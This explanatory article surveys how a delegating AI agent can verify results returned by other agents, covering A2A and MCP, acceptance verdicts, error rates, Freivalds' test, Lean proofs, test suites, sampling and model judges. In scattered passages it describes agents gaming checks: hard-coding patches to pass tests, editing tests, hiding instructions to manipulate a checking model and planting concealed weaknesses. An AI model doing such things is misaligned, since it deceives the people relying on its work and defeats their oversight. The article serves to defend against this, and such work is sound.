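# Verifying Results When One AI Agent Delegates to Another

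## Delegation between agents and the check on the receiving side

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as querying databases, running code, sending messages and placing orders. Agents also delegate work to other agents, within one company or between companies. The delegating agent then receives a result it did not produce, which may be wrong because the other agent made a mistake, was taken over by an attacker, or serves someone with different interests. Verification on the receiving side means finding out whether the result is wrong before anyone relies on it.

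Suppose a retailer uses an agent, A, to manage payments to suppliers. A hires agent B, which another company runs, to compare 2,000 supplier invoices with the retailer's delivery records and list the overcharges. Some invoices are in foreign currencies, and B delegates the conversion to a third agent, C. The retailer loses money if B misses overcharges, and wrongly accuses suppliers if B reports overcharges that don't exist.

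A is the *delegator*, the agent that hands over a task and receives the result. B is the *worker* (some papers say "delegatee"), the agent that accepts the task and returns a result. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation called its *principal*. A's principal is the retailer, and B's is the other company. The two principals may want different things. When B hands the conversion to C, B also becomes a delegator, which is called *sub-delegation*. The suppliers have none of these roles, but a false entry on the list hurts them first. For this reason, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, distinguish such affected people from the principal and argue that they need their own means of complaint and remedy.

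The *delegation boundary* is the point where a task or its result passes from one agent's control to another's. A cannot see what B does beyond this boundary, or whether B does anything. The *verifier* is the program, model or person that decides whether a returned result may be accepted. It matters who operates the verifier, which could be a script inside A, a separate service or a clerk in the retailer's accounts department.

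### Two crossings, two questions

Every delegation crosses the boundary twice, first when A sends the request to B. B must then check whether A has the authority to make it, which here means whether the retailer allowed A to share these invoices and spend this money. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' access rights, requires any permission an agent uses to rest on a permission that some human originally held, a valid chain of delegations from that human to the agent, and a scope that is still in force. A mandate, which is a signed and limited permission from the principal, is one way to show such a chain.

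When the result comes back, A has to decide whether to accept it. This is a separate question from whether B had authority, because B may have been allowed to read the invoices and still have compared them badly, or may have produced a perfect list from records it had no right to open. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on purchases by AI agents, describes a case in which an agent with valid authorisation makes a valid payment to an honest merchant, who delivers exactly what the agent ordered, but the user still loses because the agent ordered the wrong thing. A verifier that only compares the delivery with the order would not catch this mistake.

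Checking the returned result is harder than checking A's authorisation, at least in the invoice case. Somebody can write down and sign the retailer's authorisation in advance, but nobody knows whether 2,000 comparisons are correct until somebody has done the work.

### What signatures, hashes and protocols establish

Two cryptographic tools appear in almost every proposal. A *hash* is a short string of fixed length computed from a file. Changing one digit on one invoice changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. With these tools, A can establish that the list came from the holder of B's key and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether a particular supplier overcharged. An agent that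 signs a false statement only makes it traceable. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) starts from this point and proposes messages that carry their own evidence.

The message will often travel over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 and that now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, lists four objects that the protocol standardises: an *agent card* that describes an agent and how to reach it, a *task*, the *messages* about the task, and the *artifact* that the task produces. The design assumes that the other agent is opaque, so A gets no access to B's tools, memory, model or plan, only a task number and the states the task passes through.

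One of those states is "completed", which Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, defines as a task that "has finished successfully". The worker's own program can send this status before anyone has checked the result, as it does in the sample server code that Ghumare prints, where "completed" is sent immediately after the artifact. A2A also has no state for a result that the delegator turns down, since its "rejected" state is for a worker that declines a task. Once a task is "completed", any further message to it produces an error, so A has to open a new task if it wants the list redone.

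Signatures in A2A are similarly limited. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, explains that a signed agent card lets A confirm that the card came from the domain it names. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the specification separates this check from the decision whether to trust the organisation behind the domain with the work. Programmers could write an A2A extension that sends evidence along with a result, but A would need to check that evidence too, because A2A's own guidance, which AGNTCY quotes, is to treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input.

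The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's programming kits. Jones and Blount's *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (2026) illustrates the division of labour between A2A and MCP with a restaurant manager's agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents over A2A and reads its own stock list over MCP. In the invoice case, A would delegate to B over A2A, and B might read the delivery records over MCP. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a software library turns the model's request into an MCP message, a server matches it to a tool, and the tool's output returns the same way. The guidance also finds that the specification falls short on key points of security.

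Zhu and Cai conclude that both protocols help systems work together but that neither establishes trustworthy delegation. This is hardly a defect in a message format, but it means the decision to accept has to happen outside the protocols.

### The acceptance check, step by step

The check uses the task as A set it, the acceptance criteria, the result, and any evidence that comes with it. The *acceptance criteria* are the conditions that a result must meet. A has to set them before B starts, since otherwise the result itself tends to become the standard. For the invoices, they might require that each of the 2,000 invoice numbers appears exactly once, every alleged overcharge cites a delivery record, the sums add up, and each conversion uses the published exchange rate for the invoice date. The evidence would then include the cited delivery records and the exchange rates that C used.

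The verifier first checks whether the file is readable and belongs to this task. It then determines where the evidence came from and whether it is still current. Finally, it compares the result with the criteria one by one and issues one of three *verdicts*.

- *Accept*: the result meets every criterion. A uses the list.
- *Reject*: the result fails at least one. Sixty invoices are missing, say, and A sends the job back with the reason, or gives it to another worker.
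- *Unresolved*: the verifier cannot tell. Thirty of the overcharges may rest on delivery records that it has no permission to open. Redoing the work would not help here; A needs more evidence, or a person with wider access.

A may not use the list under either of the last two verdicts, and its next step should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes reversibility the deciding factor. If the effects of failed work can be undone, the delegator may automatically delegate the work again. If the effects are irreversible and the task is critical, the delegator must stop at once or call in a human. A list of overcharges saved in a folder is harmless, so A can retry. If B had also been sending demands to suppliers as it worked, a failed check should stop the job.

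In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) present a working check of this kind for computer networks. In their system, EvidenceNet, several agents each control one router, a device that directs network traffic, and together they carry out a change that affects the whole network. A contract written beforehand lists every observation needed to show that the change worked. For each observation, it specifies which router must supply it, the exact query to run, the condition for success and how recent the answer must be. Agents can propose changes and interpret what they see, but they cannot edit the contract or declare their own success. If the check fails, the system allows one round of repair, collects all the evidence again and repeats the check. If that check also fails, the system stops, because repeated repairs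 could do damage.

### When no verdict arrives

A verifier can also fail to produce a verdict. It may crash, run out of time, or, if it is a language model, return a paragraph from which no program can extract one of the three answers. A should treat each of these failures as a refusal, which engineers call *failing closed*. If a missing verdict counted as acceptance, a worker could get a bad list accepted just by making the verifier fail, perhaps with a file too large for it to open.

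Zhang and colleagues build the policy into the logic of their gate. Slightly simplified, it admits a set of evidence *D* only if

$$A(D) = C \wedge X \wedge V \wedge \bigwedge_{o}\,[\,B_o \wedge F_o \wedge Q_o \wedge S_o\,]$$

where ∧ means "and", and the bracket has to hold for every required observation *o*. *C* demands a usable record of every observation, and a response from the verifier (here a language model) that rules on each of them exactly once. *X* covers conditions that link observations, such as two routers reporting the same value. *V* is the model's overall recommendation. Within the bracket, *B* ties a record to its proper source and query, *F* demands that it is current, *Q* applies the success condition, and *S* is the model's support for that single observation. Ordinary code evaluates everything except *V* and *S*. Since "and" joins all the terms, a missing one blocks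 admission just as a false one does, and the model's approval cannot rescue evidence that has failed a mechanical test.

If A fails closed, a worker that keeps sending unreadable files can hold it up indefinitely, and the delay itself does harm if a payment deadline is near. A therefore needs a plan for refusals, with a limit on retries and somebody to call.

### Two error rates

A verifier's *false-accept rate* is the share of bad results that it accepts, and its *false-reject rate* is the share of good results that it rejects. Either rate means little without the other. Zhang and colleagues, for example, replayed 45 recorded sequences of router commands on live test networks. Of these, 32 left the network in the intended state and 13 did not. A baseline that judged success from the command record alone rejected all 45, so its false-accept rate was zero but its false-reject rate was 100%.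 EvidenceNet, which inspected the network after the change, agreed with a separate evaluator in all 45 cases. But the sample had only 13 failures, so a verifier with an underlying false-accept rate of about 20% could still have accepted none of them.

The chance that an accepted result is bad differs from the false-accept rate because it also depends on how many of the incoming results are bad. Suppose A's verifier accepts 20% of bad lists and rejects 10% of good ones. If the workers are careful and only 10 lists in 100 are bad, it accepts 2 bad lists and 81 good ones, so about 2% of the lists A uses are bad. If the workers are careless and 50 in 100 are bad, it accepts 10 bad lists and 45 good ones, so the share is about 18%.

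Retries make it more likely that a bad list will be accepted. If a worker submits five bad lists, each with an independent 20% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That probability is presumably higher if the worker learns from the stated reasons for each rejection.

The "unresolved" verdict complicates the counting of errors. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues prepared 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or had gone out of date. A judge that read only the content accepted all 27, including 9 for networks that had since broken down. EvidenceNet refused all 27, although the network was working in 18 of those cases. Strictly by definition, these are 18 false rejects, but refusing was right because the evidence did not establish what it seemed to. "Unresolved"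 is the natural verdict for such cases. It is also open to abuse, because a verifier that always answered "unresolved" would score zero on both error rates, so its operator has to publish the share of unresolved verdicts alongside them.

### Where these ideas come from

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how programs could contract with one another long before language models existed. Smith simulated a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. A manager node announces a task, other nodes bid, the manager awards the contract, and the contractor sends back a report. A contractor can split its task and become a manager, as B does with C. If a contractor breaks down, its manager detects the failure and awards the work again. The protocol has ten types of message, and one of them lets a node refuse a contract, but none lets a manager refuse a finished report.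 That was reasonable enough when every node belonged to the same system and worked towards the same end.

Proof-carrying code began with the problem of how an operating system could safely run a program from a source it had no reason to trust, which Necula and Lee took up in 1996 in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Lee (1996) describes the steps. The receiver publishes a safety policy, a formal definition of what counts as safe. The producer compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy and attaches the proof. The receiver validates the proof and only then runs the program. The receiver needs no cryptography or outside authority, and the producer does the hard work. The proof shows only that the program obeys the policy, so a program for filtering network traffic could be provably safe and still filter out the wrong traffic.

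The most comprehensive recent treatment is the framework that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in February 2026. In their view, delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting up the work. Under their scheme, a delegator finds workers through markets with bids and reputations, keeps reassessing them, replaces any that fall short, and can audit both process and outcome. Tight permissions keep a single failure from spreading. The researchers also warn that a hostile worker could return subtly corrupted data, hide instructions in its result to manipulate an AI model checking it, or do the job properly but plant a concealed weakness for later use. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments.

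The most useful rule here from Tomašev and colleagues is "contract-first decomposition", which says that a delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise keep dividing the task until the pieces fit the available checks. "Find the overcharges" divides into 2,000 small comparisons, but other tasks do not divide this way. Tomašev and colleagues concede that people will disagree about subjective work even with a detailed marking scheme, and that some errors surface long after acceptance. These problems matter because acceptance in their scheme makes a provisional output final, which releases the payment, updates the worker's reputation and fixes who is liable.

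They distinguish four kinds of verification. In *direct inspection*, the delegator examines the outcome itself, which requires skill and access; the standard example is running tests on code. *Third-party audit* gives the job to a specialised agent, a human expert or a panel, and A then depends on the auditor's competence and honesty. With a *cryptographic proof*, the worker can show mathematically that a specific program produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the data. B could prove that it ran its matching program faithfully, but not that the program was good at matching. In *agreement among paid checkers*, several agents judge the result independently, and those who gave the majority answer share a reward. The hope is that the truth is the easiest answer to converge on, but a wrong majority answer also earns the reward, and checkers built on the same model may well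 agree on the same mistake.

A can inspect the invoice results directly, without trusting anyone else, because it holds both sets of documents. But if A redid all 2,000 comparisons itself, it would not have needed to hire B.

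## Checking a result by recomputation, tests and proofs

Redoing all of B's work would defeat the purpose of delegating it, so A needs checks that take less work than the task. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Some tasks have no such shortcut. Checking whether a translation of a novel is faithful, for example, requires reading both books.

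The table lists the main methods, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What A does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | Does the whole task again | The result agrees with A's own |
| Certificate | Checks extra data that B returned with the answer | The answer is right for the exact question asked |
| Machine-checked proof | Runs a proof checker on B's proof | A precise statement is true, often for every possible input |
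| Test suite | Runs B's program on chosen inputs | The program is right on those inputs |
| Random sample | Redoes a random part of the work | Widespread errors are unlikely |

The order can flip in practice. A flawless proof of a badly chosen statement may be worth less than a handful of good tests.

### Doing the work again

Full recomputation suits the parts of a task that take little computation. A computer can convert a few hundred euro amounts and add up a column in well under a second, so A should redo all of B's arithmetic. The part of B's job that takes the most work is finding the right delivery record for each invoice when suppliers and warehouses describe the same goods differently.

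Recomputation has problems besides cost. If A runs the same program as B, it repeats any bug in that program. If the work involves a language model, two honest runs may differ, and the difference does not show which run is wrong. A could pay a second worker and compare the answers, but then it pays for every list twice.

### Freivalds' test

The classic example of a cheap check comes from the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, who published it in 1977. It concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose B multiplies two matrices *X* and *Y*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns *Z* as the product. The textbook method needs *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries, so *n*³ in total. To check *Z*, A draws a column *r* of *n* random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

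$$X(Yr) = Zr$$

Because of the brackets, A first multiplies *Y* by *r*, which gives a single column, and then multiplies *X* by that column, so it never multiplies two full matrices. Each of the three products takes at most *n*² multiplications. For *n* = 10,000, the textbook method needs a trillion multiplications, while one round of the test needs at most 300 million.

If *Z* is correct, the two sides agree for every *r*, so A never rejects a correct product. If *Z* is wrong, then the difference *D* = *XY* − *Z* has at least one entry that is not zero, say *d*ᵢⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. A wrong *Z* passes only if *Dr* is zero in every row, including row *i*, where

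$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij}\,r_j + (\text{terms without } r_j)$$

With all the other entries of *r* fixed, switching *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *d*ᵢⱼ, which is not zero, so at most one of the two values can make the sum zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most one half. If A repeats the test with 20 independent random columns, the probability falls to at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take at most 6 billion multiplications, about 170 times fewer than the textbook method.

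The false-reject rate is therefore zero, and the false-accept rate is below one in a million, even if B altered only one carefully chosen entry out of 100 million. A can get nearly the same bound in a single round by drawing the entries of *r* from a million values instead of two, because at most one of those values can make the sum zero.

A must draw *r* after B returns *Z*, because if B knew *r* in advance, it could construct a wrong matrix that passes the check. The arithmetic must also be exact. With rounded decimals, the two sides differ slightly even when *Z* is correct, so A must allow some tolerance and will miss errors smaller than that.

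Until recently, nobody knew whether multiplying matrices is inherently harder than checking the product, or whether the known methods were just poor. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that OpenAI published in November 2026, with a version that a computer can check. According to the proof, the best possible method needs a number of operations that grows as *n*²·²⁵, whereas many researchers had expected *n*². Freivalds' test needs a number that grows as *n*², so checking always takes fewer operations than multiplying when the matrices are large enough. The guaranteed gap is modest, a factor of about ten at *n* = 10,000 if one ignores constants. The gap in practice is much larger because the methods people use are far from the best possible.

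The test catches errors so well because multiplying by *r* combines all the entries in a row of *Z* into one number, and a single wrong entry changes that number at least half the time. Recomputing a few randomly chosen entries of *Z* would almost certainly miss the error. Invoices don't combine in this way, because whether one supplier overcharged has no bearing on whether another did.

### Certificates and verifiable computing

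A *certificate* is extra data that a worker returns with an answer to make it easy to check. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not a prime number. If B reports that an invoice bills 500 units when only 480 arrived, the certificate is the delivery record's number. A can then check the report by looking up that one record, even though B may have had to search thousands to find it.

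It is harder to certify that something does not exist. If B reports that no delivery matches an invoice, it has no record to point to. But if the delivery records are sorted by order number, B can name the two records that the missing one would fall between. A then checks that those two are adjacent, which works as long as A trusts the sorting.

Freivalds' test and the delivery record each fit one kind of task. Researchers in *verifiable computing* try to provide such a check for any computation. The worker runs an agreed program *F* on an agreed input *x* and returns the output *y* with a proof that *y* = *F*(*x*). Checking the proof must take the verifier much less work than running *F*.

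In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy showed that a verifier can, in principle, check a computation by reading only a few randomly chosen places in it. The worker writes out the computation in a redundant code, in which a single false step forces errors in many places. In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had the verifier question the worker instead. They treat the computation as layers of simple operations. The verifier uses random questions to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the one before, until only a claim about the input remains, which it can check itself.

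Gennaro, Gentry and Parno gave the field its name and a standard definition in 2010. Their scheme has four steps:

1. A prepares two keys for the function *F*. The public key encodes *F* and goes to B. A keeps the secret key.
2. For each input *x*, A uses the secret key to produce an encoded input for B and a secret value that it keeps.
3. B computes on the encoded input and returns an encoded output.
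4. A uses the secret key and the secret value to decode the output. It obtains either *y* or a refusal.

The definition requires that A always decodes the right answer from honest work and that a dishonest worker cannot get A to accept a wrong one. A performs the first step only once, so the effort is worthwhile when B applies the same function to many inputs.

For a long time, proving that a computation was done correctly took far too much computing to be practical. When researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built a working system in 2012, they had to reduce the computation required by earlier theoretical designs by a factor of about 10²⁰. Engineers now use such proofs in blockchains, but general-purpose versions still greatly increase the amount of computation the worker must do.

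Even with faster proofs, the two parties have to write down *F* exactly before the work starts. In the scheme of Gennaro and colleagues, *F* must be a circuit of elementary logical operations. The rule "Flag a line if the billed quantity exceeds the delivered quantity under the same order number" can be turned into such a circuit. But suppose a supplier bills two pallets and the warehouse records 96 boxes. Unless the rule includes the number of boxes on a pallet, B can return a valid proof and a wrong list. If B uses a language model to match the records, then *F* is that model, and a valid proof doesn't rule out the model's mistakes.

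### Machine-checked proofs

The worker can use a machine-checked proof to establish a general statement, such as "this program returns the right answer for every input". An early use was proof-carrying code, a 1996 scheme in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe. Today much of this work happens in Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so if the kernel is sound, the check is equally reliable whether the worker is skilled, careless or hostile.

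The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For malicious attempts it recommends a tool called comparator. A writes a *challenge file* with the statement to be proved but no proof, and B sends back a file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds B's file in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the proof. It then checks that B's statement matches A's exactly, including every definition the statement depends on, and that the proof uses only permitted assumptions. In comparator's strictest mode, several independently written kernels must all accept the proof.

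Real bugs have shown the need for several kernels. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement past the kernel, even when the user ran comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an outside checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that one proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. The developers have since fixed both, and a worker would have needed great skill to use them. Most of the practical risk is probably that the proved statement is not the one A meant, which Lean cannot check.

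Ten AI agents wrote a data compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for any file under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone would also hold for a program that leaves every file unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set an AI agent to attack lean-zip with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, which is remarkable for this type of software, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the Lean runtime, the software on which every Lean program runs. The other was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes was enough to crash it.

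The formal statement can also be narrower than the text around it, as with the matrix result above. Maier points out that OpenAI's manuscript allows methods that use division, while the Lean version covers only methods without it. The difference hardly matters in this case because a theorem from 1973 covers most of it. In general, a delegator should accept only what the formal statement covers and treat the rest of the document as unchecked.

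For the invoices, B could prove that its matching program never assigns one delivery record to two invoices, but not that a delivery record is accurate, because that depends on what happened in a warehouse.

### How often work passes its tests and is still wrong

A test suite is a set of inputs with known correct outputs. It is the usual check for code, and A could check the invoices in a similar way by mixing in 50 whose answers it already knows. A pass shows only that B's work is right on those cases, and its work on the rest may be worse.

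Most of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. An agent reads a report and writes a *patch*, a change to the code, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patched program passes a set of tests. *EviACT* (2026) presents a repair agent and examines by hand 100 of its patches that passed the tests on four benchmarks. Of these, 78 were correct and 12 fitted the tests without solving the general problem, for instance by hard-coding the expected behaviour. The other 10 could not be judged because the problem report and the tests did not settle the right behaviour. So between 12% and 22% of these patches were wrong.

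The share of passing patches that are wrong can be much higher for security fixes. *SoK* (2026) reviews the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which AI systems find and repair vulnerabilities, and also tests two other agents. Manual review found that 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from an agent called MultiRetrieval. Some of these patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did, and one made an image converter produce wrong colours at the edges. Most of the competitors' systems did better. The more accurate ones all did extra checking, such as trying several different attacks on each patch or running the patched program on many random inputs.

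METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked the broader question of whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, according to the news site The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some objections were about code quality, so the rejection rate is not an error rate. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they could not respond to criticism as a human contributor would.

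*SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and analyses 100 patches that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. The logic was wrong in 47 of them, and another 35 handled the main case but not the unusual ones. The paper suggests that training is partly responsible, since it often rewards models for passing tests. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traces some defects to written reasoning in which the agent narrows the task to what it expects the tests to cover. A delegator can keep its tests secret, or generate new ones after the work comes back, for the same reason that A draws its random column late in Freivalds' test.

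Stricter tests can reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* found that for 53 of the 500 problems, its new tests demanded details specific to the original developers' fix. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) suggests that the problem may be bigger. It used 55 patches labelled as wrong, nearly all because they failed a *SWE-ABS* test. On a later reading, the problem report required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases, did not require it in 32, and was unclear in 14. The other three patches had been relabelled by hand and failed no test. Many of the 55 patches may therefore have correctly solved the problem as reported.

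The original tests have the same weakness. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, partly because models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had also audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. It later found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, were also broken. OpenAI says this happens because developers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any valid solution must do.

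These studies measure different things, so their figures should not be averaged. But they all show that tests written for another purpose make poor acceptance criteria, because they accept a substantial number of wrong results and reject a substantial number of correct ones. The wrong patches here came from agents that were, as far as anyone knows, trying to do the job. A worker trying to get a bad result accepted would presumably succeed more often.

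### Random samples, and what they cannot find

When A has neither a certificate nor a useful test, it can redo part of the work. Suppose B returns a file with one line for each of the 2,000 invoices, marked "correct" or "overcharged". A draws 100 lines at random and redoes them. If *w* lines are wrong, the probability that the sample contains none of them is

$$\frac{\binom{2000-w}{100}}{\binom{2000}{100}} \approx 0.95^{\,w}$$

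since each wrong line has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample. With 20 wrong lines, A misses all of them about 36% of the time. With one wrong line, it misses it 95% of the time.

Detection improves slowly as the sample grows. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 wrong lines, A has to redo about 280. If only one line is wrong, it has to redo 1,900, which is nearly all of them. A clean sample of 100 does not show that the file is clean, because A would still see one about 5% of the time if 58 lines were wrong. Sampling is good at detecting a worker that is careless throughout, but bad at detecting one that falsifies a single large invoice. A can improve its odds of catching the latter by making expensive invoices more likely to enter the sample.

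As with the random column, A must choose the sample after B has delivered. Otherwise B could do those 100 lines well and make up the others.

The set A samples from matters even more. Suppose B returns only a list of 80 overcharges and has left out 20 others. A could check every entry on the list and find all 80 correct without discovering the omissions. To find them, A has to sample from the 1,920 invoices that B did not list, and a sample of 100 from those would still miss all 20 about a third of the time.

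The acceptance criteria should therefore require a line for every invoice, including the ones B considers correct, with the delivery record that supports it. If B misses an incorrect invoice, it will then have made a false statement about that invoice, which A can check and for which B can be held responsible. The same method works for other searches only if somebody can list everything the worker was supposed to look at, which nobody can do for a request such as "find all the relevant court rulings".

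### Splitting a task until the checks fit

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule called contract-first decomposition. Before work begins, the delegator should keep dividing a task until every part fits an available check, such as recomputation, a test or a proof.

The invoice task splits well:

- *Currency conversion.* A recomputes every amount from the published rates.
- *Matching invoices to deliveries.* B returns a record number for each invoice, and A looks it up.
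- *Invoices with no match.* B names the neighbouring records, and A samples the invoices by hand as well, because a delivery may have gone in under the wrong order number.
- *Unclear cases*, such as goods that arrived damaged. A person in the accounts department decides.

The last part has no automatic check, and splitting it further would not produce one. Tomašev and colleagues account for such parts by letting the delegator assign some of them to humans. They also note that negotiating and verifying add overhead, so skipping the whole procedure is more efficient for small, low-risk tasks.

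Now suppose the retailer wants to know why its transport costs rose this year and what to do about it. A can confirm that the figures in B's report match the accounts, rerun the calculations and check that the cited documents contain what B attributes to them. But a report could pass all these checks and still overlook the main cause. Splitting the report into smaller claims gives A more facts to check, but deciding which questions to ask and how to combine the answers still requires judgement. Somebody has to check the split itself, because correct answers to the wrong questions would not help the retailer.

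How hard a research result is to verify depends on whether it can be checked without retracing the search that produced it, not on how open-ended that search was. Nobody can predict how long the search for a mathematical proof will take or where it will lead, yet checking the finished proof with a kernel is routine. Even in mathematics, only the formalised part can be checked this way. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October 2026 after a sign error came to light, and none of the three had a formal proof.

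Tomašev and colleagues seem inconsistent about how strict their rule is. They call it a binding constraint, which taken literally would forbid delegating the transport question. Elsewhere they write that tasks such as open-ended research require either highly trusted workers or expensive human oversight, which implies that one may delegate them. The weaker reading is more useful, because splitting a task reduces the part that A has to take on trust and shows A where that part is, but rarely eliminates it.

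### Checking the final state, and what else changed

So far B has returned a document or a program, but often the task is to change something, such as marking the 80 overcharged invoices as disputed in the retailer's accounting database. The result is then the state of the database, which A can query directly instead of relying on B's message that the work is done. Zhu and Cai require verifiers in general to compare the observed state with the objective and the constraints, and not to ask the model whether it thinks it succeeded. Benchmarks for agents that use websites and desktop software already check results this way. Confirming that B issued the expected commands is not enough either, since a command can fail, or succeed without having the intended effect.

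Checking a program's output state catches errors that other checks miss. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, includes a check that compares the program's output state on harmless inputs with the expected state. On average, 75.5% of patches passed this check, while 95.7% passed a check for renewed memory errors. Without the output-state check, the share of problems counted as solved would have been 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points higher, depending on the agent. The increase would have been 9.4 points for an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check is still needed with newer models.

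If A checks only that the 80 invoices are now marked as disputed, it will miss any other changes B might have made to the database, such as altering a supplier's bank details by accident or on purpose. To catch these, A needs a copy of the database from before the work, which it can compare with the current version. Since A knows which changes it asked for, it can reject any result that contains another one, without having to predict what might go wrong. If other people are using the database at the same time, A has to separate their changes from B's, for example by having B work on a copy.

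Code repositories make the comparison easy because version-control software records every changed line. For this reason, Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that clicks through a user's account. A should look especially at changes to the tests, because a worker can make a failing program pass by editing them. The verifier should therefore run its own copy of the tests, not the one returned with the work. A list of changed lines doesn't explain what the lines do, so a concealed weakness of the kind Tomašev and colleagues warn about could be in a line that A expected B to change.

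Some side effects leave no trace in the state that A inspects. B may have emailed a supplier, or changed a record and changed it back before finishing. It may also have kept a copy of all 2,000 invoices, and the database and the returned list would still look correct.

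## Checking a result with another AI model

For some results, such as the report on the retailer's transport costs, no exact test covers what matters most, so somebody has to read and judge them. A person in the accounts department could do this for one report but not for hundreds a day, so A may ask another language model to do it. Researchers call this *LLM-as-a-judge*.

A may also need a model when a criterion is easy for people to judge but hard to program. A language model may identify the two pallets on an invoice as possibly the same goods as the 96 boxes in the delivery record, while an ordinary program needs a rule for every such case. If an exact check exists for part of the result, A should run it as well, and its result should always take precedence over the model's. EvidenceNet, the verifier for computer networks, works this way.

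Models judge some kinds of work better than others. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking by a model helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and least with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. But A often has the least need for a model's help with the kinds of work that models seem to judge best. For example, a short program can check a Sudoku.

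### What the verifier sees and what it may do

The simplest arrangement gives the verifier only the task, the criteria and the result. The verifier can detect that the report contradicts itself or leaves out a region, but it can't tell a plausible invention from a real finding. With a full record of the work, it could also detect that B never opened the fuel invoices, but such records are long and usually come from B. If the task was to change something, the verifier can check the live environment, such as the retailer's database, which provides the best evidence of the three but requires the widest access.

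The verifier's tools matter for a similar reason. A verifier that can run code can repeat B's tests instead of relying on B's log of them. Running B's code exposes the verifier to any harm it might do, so the verifier has to run it in a sandbox.

Many verifiers score a result against a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria that each get a yes or no. A then learns which criterion failed instead of getting a general impression. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends also letting the judge answer "Unknown" (the same as "unresolved") when the evidence is insufficient, because a judge that must choose yes or no may make up a verdict.

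When a verifier repairs small mistakes in a report, it adds work of its own that nobody has checked.

### TeamBench

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. This benchmark divides each task among three agents. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot change any files. The Executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements, the files and the Executor's test logs, then passes or fails the work, but it cannot change files or run anything. Each agent works in its own container, an isolated part of the computer, and operating-system permissions enforce the limits on each role. The tasks include fixing software bugs, repairing data pipelines and investigating system failures. A script called the *deterministic grader* scores every submission and always gives the same work the same score.

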